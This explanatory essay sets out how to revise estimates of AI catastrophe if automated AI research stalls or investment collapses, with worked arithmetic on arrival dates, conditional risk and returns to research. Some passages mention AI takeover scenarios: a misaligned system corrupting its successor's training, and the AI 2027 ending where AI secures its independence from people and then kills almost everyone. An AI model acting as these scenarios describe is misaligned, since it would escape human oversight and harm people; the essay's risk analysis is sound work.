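# How to update estimates of AI catastrophe if automated AI research stalls or AI investment collapses

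## What is being estimated and what could disappoint

Many AI researchers, forecasters and company heads have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Many of these estimates rest on two assumptions: that AI systems will soon speed up AI research itself, and that investors will keep paying for the chips and data centres the work needs. If either assumption fails, anyone who holds an estimate will have to decide how far to lower it, and that depends on what exactly they were estimating.

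### What people mean by p(doom)

There is no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base estimates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes p(doom) figures as experts' best guesses, made with little empirical evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a figure of 10% to 20%, but thinks that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not act on these figures because no validated model or method produces them.

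That objection is weaker against revising an estimate than against basing a law on it. A person whose 10% is a guess can still ask whether a piece of news should lower it to 9% or to 3%. But they need to know what the 10% refers to, and the estimates circulating in 2026 refer to quite different things.

In a September 2026 post quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, or by about 2036, at more than 10%. The same month, the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, whose answers it had collected in December 2024. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But AI Impacts had asked about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss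 of human power, which includes futures where everyone survives. The question also had no deadline, as Globaia's *How It Could Go* points out, so a researcher who answered 10% may have been thinking of 2030 or of 2200.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive, roughly 800 million, within five years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 separate AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Their examples of a catastrophic outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The two groups may disagree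 about AI, but we can't tell from these estimates because the second group's threshold for catastrophe was much lower.

The deadline can matter just as much. The institute also put its question to four leading AI models, and their median forecast for the same event rose more than a thousandfold, from 0.01% for the following twelve months to 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

Estimates also change meaning as people repeat them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as Axios reports in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The Forecasting Research Institute restated this as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. In an example from the discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Bob tells Alice that the risk is about 5%, meaning the risk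 of extinction. He also thinks humanity is 95% likely to lose control to AI, which he accepts for the sake of progress. Alice comes to believe that he thinks loss of control is only 5% likely.

Harford's remedy, borrowed from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is to tie the forecast to a defined event and a deadline. An estimate that may need revising later should also state what the forecaster assumed about the pace of AI progress.

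### How AI could speed up AI research

AI companies improve their systems with more and better chips and with better software, which includes algorithms, training data and code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how improvements in software could begin to produce further improvements in software.

The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI systems learned to do the work of the best of them, at a running cost like that of today's systems, a company could run as many copies as its compute allows (compute is the computing hardware and time used to train, test and run AI). Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer already has enough compute for the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. A workforce of that size should find software improvements faster. Those improvements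 would make the next AI system better at research or cheaper to run, so the effective workforce would grow again. The new system could start work almost at once, without the years it takes to build a chip factory.

If each turn of this loop came faster than the last, years of AI progress could happen in months or less, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The loop could also fade, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The balance between these two forces is called returns to research effort.

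Specialists disagree about which is more likely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers and finds them divided over whether an intelligence explosion would happen, even though many in the field regard automated AI research as its most urgent risk. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is firmly sceptical. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he grants that AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery under human direction, but he expects improvements that require new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. He draws an analogy with biology, where chemists can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one. The analogy is a reason to doubt that the last step to full automation is easy, but it is weaker evidence that the step is far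 off, since AI can speed up its own improvement while people still supply some of the ideas.

The loop matters to arguments about catastrophe because it would bring dangerous AI sooner and could also make that AI more dangerous when it comes. Chan and colleagues give several mechanisms for the added danger. Society would have less time to prepare. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one patient at a time. Humans would see less of the research as AI took it over, and a system with the wrong goals could corrupt the training of its successor. A company or state that got far ahead could escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures place on it.

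Other arguments depend much less on the loop. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better alignment, meaning better methods of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Axios reports that he also fears a rapid cycle of self-improvement. But his warning depends on what people build and how well they understand it, so it would still apply to a superintelligence that took forty years to arrive. For someone who reasons this way, slower progress gives people more time to work on alignment but does not remove the danger.

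### A stall and an investment bust

From here on, a "stall" means a lasting failure of research automation to speed up AI progress, whatever the cause. An "investment bust" means a steep fall in AI share prices, in lending to AI companies and in spending on data centres. Either can happen without the other, although journalists tend to treat them as one event, "the AI bubble bursting".

Automated AI research could stall while investment is plentiful. Chan and colleagues point out that a large training run can take three months or more, and that some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. AI could write all of a company's code, and the next model might still arrive no sooner than before because everyone is waiting for experiments to finish. Investors might not mind much, since AI that improves at its old pace can still find plenty of buyers, and a company can make good profits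 without coming near an intelligence explosion.

Investors can also withdraw while the research goes well, for reasons unrelated to whether an AI system can do an AI researcher's job. On 5 November 2026, technology shares fell sharply in the United States after the Democratic Party won the midterm elections. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that the result would delay data centre construction, and to higher interest rates that had already made it hard for smaller firms to raise money.

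A long collapse in AI investment could stall automated research by leaving too little compute for experiments. A stall that became public could in turn scare off investors who had paid for faster progress. Anyone who sees both has to work out whether one caused the other to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

### Risk by a date, eventual risk and conditional risk

An unexplained p(doom) figure could refer to any of three probabilities, and a stall in automated AI research or a collapse in AI investment would affect each differently. Risk by a date is the probability that catastrophe happens before a stated year. Eventual risk is the probability that it ever happens. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that advanced AI arrives in a stated period. Advanced AI here means AI that does nearly all research and strategic work better than people.

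For example, a woman has ordered a motorcycle for January 2027 and plans to ride it for five years. If each year of riding carries a 2% chance of a serious crash, her risk of a crash is about 4% by the end of 2028 and about 10% eventually.

Now the dealer tells her that the motorcycle will come a year late. Her risk by the end of 2028 halves, to 2%. Her eventual risk stays at about 10%, because she still has five years of riding ahead of her. Her conditional risk, the chance of a crash given that the motorcycle arrives in January 2028, is also about 10%, unless the extra year changes how she rides. Taking lessons would lower it, and forgetting what she knew would raise it. If there is a one-in-five chance that she loses interest and cancels the order while she waits, her eventual risk drops to about 8%, but her conditional risk doesn't change.

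The expert panel's answers about AI follow a similar pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts gave separate forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant ("slow") and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks ("rapid"). The figures are median forecasts, again for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people.

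| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate of the risk by 2030 is about a twelfth as high in the slow scenario as in the rapid one, and their estimate of the risk by 2100 is a fifth as high. In their view, then, slow progress this decade removes much of the risk but also delays some of it to later decades. The estimates in the rapid row are close to the risk conditional on advanced AI, since AI in that scenario would count as advanced or nearly so. The slow scenario specifies how far AI gets by 2030 but not why it got no further, so the forecasts can't show whether the risk would differ if progress slowed for lack of ideas rather than lack of money.

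### The order of the update

As of December 2026, measures of research automation are still rising. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. AI shares have fallen steeply. By 25 November, the main index of US-listed chip companies was more than 43% below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

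A person who wants to revise an estimate can take the work in this order:

1. Split the estimate into the dates when advanced AI might arrive and the danger it would bring on arrival.
2. If AI research seems to have stalled, work out the cause, because a shortage of compute may end sooner than a shortage of ideas.
3. Check that the stall is real, and that progress has not simply moved to where the usual measures miss it.
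4. If investors have pulled out, decide how far their retreat is evidence about AI, and how far it reflects interest rates, debt or politics.
5. Move the arrival dates.
6. Revise the danger for an arrival at those later dates, which could go down or up.
7. Go through the routes to catastrophe one at a time, since some of them need fast progress and others need only the AI that already exists.
8. Try the method on a real case, such as the fall in AI share prices in late 2026.
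9. Write down in advance which future evidence would change the number, and by how much.

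## Splitting the estimate into arrival dates and danger on arrival

An estimate of the risk from advanced AI combines a judgement about when such AI will arrive, if ever, with a judgement about how likely catastrophe is once it does. A research stall or a collapse in investment directly affects the first judgement and only indirectly affects the second, so people can revise their estimates more easily if they have written down the two judgements separately.

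People who disagree about the overall estimate may agree about one of its parts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, most of them with outstanding forecasting records, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. The two groups gave similar chances that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group), but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

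### The formula

To put the two judgements together, divide the future into periods that don't overlap. For each period, write down its arrival share, which is the probability that advanced AI first arrives in that period. Then write down the conditional risk for an arrival in that period, counting any catastrophe that follows, however much later. Multiply the two numbers for each period and add up the results:

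eventual risk = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

Here a₁ is the arrival share of the first period, c₁ is its conditional risk, and so on. The arrival shares can add up to less than 100%, because advanced AI might never arrive. The remainder is the "never" share, which adds nothing to the sum because advanced AI can't cause a catastrophe if it is never built.

Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2040, a 30% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. They put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it arrives before 2040 and 5% if it arrives later. Their eventual risk is then (50% × 10%) + (30% × 5%), or 6.5%. Their risk by 2040 is roughly the first term, 5%, but a catastrophe could come years after advanced AI arrives, and less capable AI could cause one too.

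### A forecast from 2022

Few people have published estimates of both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be on arrival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that researchers had put much effort into predicting the arrival date, and apparently much less into how that date would affect the risk. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, found the same gap in surveys. He asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to estimate the risk for different arrival dates and posted his own estimates, which he described as very rough.

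| Arrival of AGI | Arrival share | Conditional risk | Added to eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Lifland did not define AGI (artificial general intelligence) in the post. In the arithmetic below, it means advanced AI.

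The table implies a median arrival around 2050, but Lifland no longer holds these dates. By January 2026 his median was 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The group moved its dates earlier again that April, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and slightly earlier still in August. The table is still useful for practice because it gives a separate conditional risk for each period.

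The first row has lapsed, since AGI did not arrive before 2025. The other arrival shares add up to 99%, so each has to be divided by 0.99 to bring the total back to 100%. Eventual risk is then 50.3%, and risk by 2040 is 20.4%. (Nearly two years of the second period have also passed. Removing them would lower the risk by 2040 by about one percentage point and barely change the eventual risk.)

Suppose that a stall convinces someone with these estimates that AGI won't arrive in the 2030s. They move that decade's whole share, now 28.3%, to the period after 2060. Their risk by 2040 drops from 20.4% to 4.8%, but their eventual risk drops only from 50.3% to 47.5%.

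The eventual risk changes so little because the 28.3% has moved from a period where the conditional risk is 55% to one where it is 45%. The change is the share moved times the difference between the two conditional risks, or 28.3% × 10 percentage points, which is about 2.8 percentage points. The delay would not change the eventual risk if the two conditional risks were equal, and would raise it if later arrival were more dangerous.

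Next, suppose the same person decides that AGI may never come, and moves 10 percentage points from "after 2060" to "never". The conditional risk is 45% if AGI arrives after 2060 and zero if it never arrives, so eventual risk falls by another 4.5 points, to 43.0%. This lowers eventual risk more than delaying 28 points by at least two decades did. The risk by 2040 stays at 4.8%, because none of the 10 points came from before 2040.

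Eventual risk also depends on the conditional risks. If the person decided that the extra decades would make AGI safer, and lowered the conditional risk after 2060 from 45% to 35%, their eventual risk would fall by a further 5.7 points, to 37.3%.

### The same exercise with a low estimate

Few people think advanced AI is as dangerous as Lifland did in 2022, but the pattern is much the same for an optimist who accepts his arrival shares and puts the conditional risk at 2% for every period.

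| | Lifland: risk by 2040 | Lifland: eventual risk | Optimist: risk by 2040 | Optimist: eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stall | 20.4% | 50.3% | 0.73% | 2.0% |
| 2030s share moved to after 2060 | 4.8% | 47.5% | 0.16% | 2.0% |
| 10 points then moved to "never" | 4.8% | 43.0% | 0.16% | 1.8% |

The delay removes more than three-quarters of the risk by 2040 in both cases. It leaves the optimist's eventual risk unchanged, because the optimist thinks AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to "never" then lowers eventual risk by about a tenth for both. So someone who cuts their estimate of eventual risk from 2% to 0.5% because of a stall must have come to believe that AGI will probably never arrive, or that it will be much safer when it does.

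### The chance that advanced AI never arrives

Lifland's table has no row for "never", which amounts to assuming that AGI will come eventually. But in a poll at a 2006 conference on AI at Dartmouth College, 50 of the 123 respondents said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that poll alongside their own survey of 170 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 90% probability of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2075, excluding the 16.5% of respondents who ticked "never". Those respondents meant that the probability would not reach 90% in any year. This implies a chance of more than 10% that such machines are never built, but not necessarily that they are impossible.

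Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point. The average answer, an 18% chance of existential catastrophe, is therefore conditional on that assumption and isn't tied to a date. A respondent who gave that answer but also saw a 20% chance that the machines would never exist would have to multiply 18% by 0.8 to get an eventual risk of 14.4%.

A more recent set of arrival dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work they do, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by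 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these by 80% gives five equal shares:

- Before 2039: 20%
- 2039 to 2050: 20%
- 2050 to 2065: 20%
- 2065 to 2100: 20%
- After 2100 or never: 20%

These shares are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions. The last share includes both "never" and "after 2100", a distinction that matters for eventual risk but not for risk by 2100. If the conditional risk is 50%, treating the whole share as "never" gives an eventual risk of 40%, while treating it all as "after 2100" gives 50%.

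Forecasters also deliberately leave some causes of delay out of their dates. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project (2026) has forecast when AI would reach each milestone if companies went as fast as technically feasible and governments didn't slow them down. Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who uses arrival dates from forecasts like these has to add their own probability of a slowdown and move some of the arrival shares to later periods or to "never".

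### What the sum misses when it stops at a date

If the sum stops at 2040, it counts every catastrophe that follows from an arrival before 2040, even if the catastrophe comes later. In the darker ending of AI 2027, superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and kills almost everyone in 2030. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that the AI systems are in no rush and first make sure they could survive without people. A sum that stopped at the end of 2028 would include this catastrophe even though it happens more than a year later. The gap between arrival and catastrophe is shorter for someone who counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, because AI already runs almost everything in the scenario before the killing starts.

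A simple correction is to subtract the expected gap from the deadline. With a gap of three years, risk by 2040 depends on arrivals before 2037. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year of the 2030s, this correction lowers the risk by 2040 in Lifland's table from 20.4% to 15.7%.

Some people expect a far longer gap. In the 2023 project with sceptics and worried specialists, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The institute also asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing one of these at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

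The sceptics' 30% is higher than their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 partly because it covers a wider range of harms, but its later deadline probably explains much of the difference too. Dividing 0.12% by the 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 gives a conditional risk of 0.13%. This is far too low as an estimate of eventual risk, because it leaves out everything the sceptics expect to go wrong after 2100.

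The sum also leaves out catastrophes caused by AI that doesn't count as advanced, such as a system that helps someone make a biological weapon. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario gives a rough idea of this risk, since AI in that scenario is still too limited in 2030 to count as advanced. The experts' estimate of 0.08% by 2030 is a little under 0.02% a year. At that rate, a thirty-year delay in advanced AI would add about half a percentage point to the risk.

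Half a percentage point is small next to Lifland's 50%, but it is a quarter of the optimist's 2%, so the optimist should add it as a separate term. Its size is very uncertain, because the yearly risk could rise as AI improves and because the experts were estimating the chance that more than 10% of people die, which is higher than the chance of extinction.

### Starting from a single undated number

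Many people have only one number, such as 10%, and have never said what it refers to. They should first decide which event they mean, then work out whether the number is a risk by a date, an eventual risk or a conditional risk.

Two hypothetical pieces of news can help someone work out which kind of risk their number measures. The first is that advanced AI will certainly arrive, but not until 2150. If their number would fall to almost nothing, it measured the risk by some earlier date, perhaps within their lifetime. The second is that governments are likely to ban advanced AI permanently and enforce the ban. An estimate of eventual risk should then fall, but a conditional estimate should stay the same, because it already assumes that advanced AI arrives.

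Once people know what their estimate means, they can assign a share of probability to each arrival period and work out the danger on arrival. The table below does this for an estimate of 10%, using the five equal shares from the 2026 survey. It assumes that advanced AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives and that catastrophe follows quickly. The ranges depend on how much of the last share is the chance that advanced AI never arrives.

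| What the 10% meant | Conditional risk | Risk by 2050 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2050 | 25% | 10% | 20% to 25% |
| Eventual risk | 10% to 12.5% | 4% to 5% | 10% |
| Conditional risk | 10% | 4% | 8% to 10% |

If the results look wrong to the forecaster, they should change the arrival shares, the conditional risk or the original 10% until all three are consistent. Lifland did a similar check in 2022, when he started with an overall risk of about 50%, filled in the rows by rough judgement, and found that they added up to 50.45%.

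The right update depends on which of the three readings of 10% someone meant. Suppose they respond to an investment bust by moving the 2039–2050 share to 2065–2100. Their 10% should fall to 5% if it meant the risk by 2050, but stay at 10% if it meant an eventual or conditional risk.

We often can't find out which reading of someone else's estimate is right. For example, AI Impacts' survey question set no deadline, so the same bust might halve one researcher's 10% estimate and leave another's unchanged. Anyone who relies on the survey's median should work out the update for each reading and keep the whole range of results.

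## Working out why AI research has stalled

Suppose AI systems do most of the research at AI companies, yet AI improves no faster than before. Anyone who expected a speed-up now has to shift some of the probability they placed on advanced AI arriving soon to later periods. How far they shift it depends on why the speed-up didn't happen. If a government has ordered a two-year pause, advanced AI will probably arrive about two years late. If good ideas have become so scarce that millions of AI researchers can't keep up the pace, the forecaster should stop expecting an intelligence explosion, and their dates may move decades later.

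### Diminishing returns

AI companies have already made some of the easiest improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Later improvements take more work, and the returns to research effort, r, measure whether a growing AI workforce can make up for that.

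The model behind r comes from the economics of innovation. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the level of AI software, measured for example by how little compute a company needs to train a model of a given ability.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI.
- λ (lambda) is the benefit of adding labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
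- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. If software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, E is proportional to A. Dividing both sides by A then gives the percentage growth rate:

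growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

In these examples β = 1, so r equals λ. If r is 0.7, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.62 and divides it by 2, so the next doubling takes about 1.23 times as long. If r is 1.4, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and divides it by 2, so the next takes only 0.76 times as long. In the table below, the first doubling in each case takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of software progress according to an estimate Chan and colleagues use.

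| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.23 times | the same | 0.76 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 29 months | 4.5 months | 11 days |
| Time for ten doublings | 11.4 years | 3.8 years | 17 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Even at r = 0.7, they take less than twelve years, with no extra chips and no human researchers. So an r below 1 is a reason to expect progress to slow, but AI could still improve enormously. Companies can also add chips and people. In farming and chip-making, ideas have been getting harder to find for decades, but growing numbers of researchers have kept up the pace of progress.

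A sudden switch to automated research could also cause a burst of progress at r = 0.7. If the workforce grew a hundredfold overnight, progress in the model would at first be about 25 times as fast, then slow down again. In a stall, that burst hasn't happened, so something other than a low r may be holding research back.

### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error). Its central estimates of r for the three fields are between 1.2 and 1.9. The average values of λ and β are 1.40 and 1.01, which almost exactly match the r = 1.4 column above. If r stayed at that level and nothing else limited AI progress, it would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

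The estimates of r are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could be above or below 1 in either field.

The data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and compared its growth with the average growth in software efficiency. But language models also use ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", a way of passing information past some layers of a network, which came from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate, because they had only an average. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which they consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number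 alone.

Compute also grew rapidly while researchers were making the improvements, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to better software may have come from more chips. In that case, r would be lower if compute stopped growing. But r may also be higher than the estimates, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and because one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

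Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. A similar calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1.

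But these figures measure the return to adding people and compute together, whereas automated research would multiply only the labour. If labour has a third of the weight, doubling it while compute stays the same raises total research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut every estimate of r to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6, and the explosion would fade out.

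### Too little compute for experiments

Whether that cut is right depends on how well research labour can replace compute. AI researchers test ideas by training models and comparing the results. If there is no compute left for more tests, extra researchers can plan tests more carefully, but eventually they have to wait for results. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews with AI researchers mentioned earlier (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

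*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on what AI companies bought to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and even many more researchers are little use without more chips.

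The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each of one company in one year. For each, Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of staff, their wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of compute used in research. They tested in two ways how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and got opposite results.

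In the baseline version, the compute input is total research compute. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Buyers do this when one input can replace another, which fits the estimated σ of 2.58.

In the other version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use more staff instead. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

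The value of σ strongly affects whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If σ is above 1, the explosion depends on r, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, limited compute caps research effort, and Whitfill and Wu find that progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

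The study can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for a test of how much those experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

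Researchers may be able to make progress with less compute. If they could predict how an idea would work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many tests. But this advantage would shrink as the largest models grew, unless the predictions kept improving. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that more efficient algorithms could keep speeding up experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, because the same algorithms make both more efficient.

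Some ideas also work only at large scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), companies that train the largest models have seen efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while the gains for small models have been much closer to the progress in hardware. A limit on chips could therefore slow software progress too.

A compute limit does not have to be severe. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates, using a common formula with a σ of about 0.83, that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take 12 days. If σ is 0.5 and labour and compute start out equally important, those researchers could at most double the speed. A stall caused by lack of compute when AI does nearly all the research work is therefore evidence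 that σ is low.

A company could test whether a shortage of compute is the cause. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper method: asking research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling compute would help a lot and doubling the number of researchers would hardly help, compute is the limit.

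### Work that AI can't do

Automated research could also stall because some of the work still needs people. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training still needs half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows down until AI learns to help with the rest.

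Tadepalli accounts for this problem in a model of research. The simple version of r treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Taken literally, this means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

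If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half. Total research effort can then rise about sixfold at most, however many AI systems the company runs, assuming Tadepalli's central value for how well work on one task can substitute for work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold. The stall can therefore end quite suddenly as AI learns the remaining tasks.

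An explosion in this model requires both kinds of progress to have returns above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for growth in what AI can do (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), but only 1.07 for growth in efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When simulations sampled each input from its range of uncertainty, 49% of runs produced an explosion, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. If these estimates are right, slow gains in efficiency are a more likely cause of a stall than tasks that AI can't learn. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, so the real chance of an explosion could be lower than 49%.

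Researchers often say that choosing ideas is the hardest part of research to automate. In 15 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025, researchers distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

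AI's research judgement has improved since the interviews. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anyone who blames a stall on AI's poor judgement should therefore use recent evidence and name the tasks that people still have to do.

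### Too little data or feedback

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI companies have got round this in mathematics and programming by having models attempt problems, checking the answers by computer, and training the models on the attempts that worked. AI research has some of the same advantages, because an AI system can change a training program and quickly measure whether it runs better.

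In other fields, feedback is slower or less clear. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow, and a government may not know for years whether a strategy was wise. So a stall caused by lack of feedback would probably be uneven, with AI still improving quickly at software and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter to the wider economy.

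AI that improves rapidly at programming but not at strategy would not count as advanced, so a forecaster might be right about the explosion and still have to push back their date for advanced AI. AI researchers could shorten the delay with a breakthrough, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

The evidence on how much data matters is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, but also a study finding that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same data. Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion less likely if better data explains most software progress. But they add that AI could also improve the data, by checking it and writing new problems.

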